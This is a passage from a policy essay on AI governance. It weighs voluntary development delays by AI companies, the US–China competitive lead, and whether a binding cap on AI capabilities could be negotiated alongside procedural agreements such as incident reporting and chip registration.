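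How far the companies would go is much less certain. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that no outsider saw Anthropic's original training date or can check the new one, and that the company alone decides when the delay ends. Anthropic had already reported in October, in its share prospectus, that it was delaying a model by more than a month to protect it from theft. A company has good commercial reasons to do that, so the delay may mean less than it appears to.

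The harm to Anthropic from losing six weeks is also hard to judge. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but a major index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy it. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors were not worried about the delay.

A company can slow down alone only as far as its lead allows. Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months, so a six-week slowdown would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which the United States could not manage without an international deal. He proposes that American companies pause as soon as possible to show China that they are serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, they would resume as slowly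 as they could without losing their lead.

OpenAI's argument for common standards leads to a similar conclusion. The company says its pause hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other laboratories followed comparable rules. A treaty, or at least coordinated national laws, could assure it that they do. Voluntary limits therefore strengthen the case for binding ones, as long as governments don't treat them as a substitute.

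A minister under pressure may well point to a company's delay, as others have pointed to the talks on autonomous weapons. Progress from voluntary steps has also been slow. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an international inspection agency and a possible yearly limit on the growth of AI capabilities. Companies would start by voluntarily adopting some of the agency's likely rules, and national governments would follow. More than three years later, OpenAI is still asking its rivals to agree on common standards.

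### Whether the alternative is no agreement

Defenders of procedural-first agreements reply to all these proposals that a good cap is better than a duty to report, but governments may not be able to agree on one. If the United States and China would reject a cap, insisting on one would leave the world with neither a cap nor any reports. The proposed treaties would then be useful as drafts, and the best available agreement would be one that required governments to exchange information.

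The evidence for this is currently fairly strong. President Trump and his science adviser both oppose global rules, and public campaigns for red lines and bans, including Miotti's, have not changed either government's position.

But both governments have rejected limits in general, and neither has had to respond to a specific offer. As far as the public record shows, no government has offered another something it wants in return for accepting a cap. States often reject a demand and later accept a bargain. Developing countries, for example, joined the ozone treaty in much larger numbers once it offered them money and extra time.

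An offer to China might combine a shared cap with access to advanced chips, provided that the chips stayed in monitored data centres. China would get computing power that American export controls now deny it, and the United States would get inspections. Both would find the bargain difficult. Washington would have to relax a restriction that it sees as protecting its lead, and Amodei wants to keep the export controls even though he favours coordination with China on safety. He also warns that authoritarian governments might break an agreement in secret, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Inspections would therefore have to work before China received many chips.

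China might still refuse. American negotiators rejected specific proposals for binding targets in the climate talks of 1991 and 1992. But offering a limit on AI would not require anyone to give up the procedural agreement. The two governments could start reporting incidents and registering chips while they discussed a cap or a trigger. If those talks failed, the reports would continue, and defenders of the procedural approach would have better evidence that it was the most the two powers would accept.
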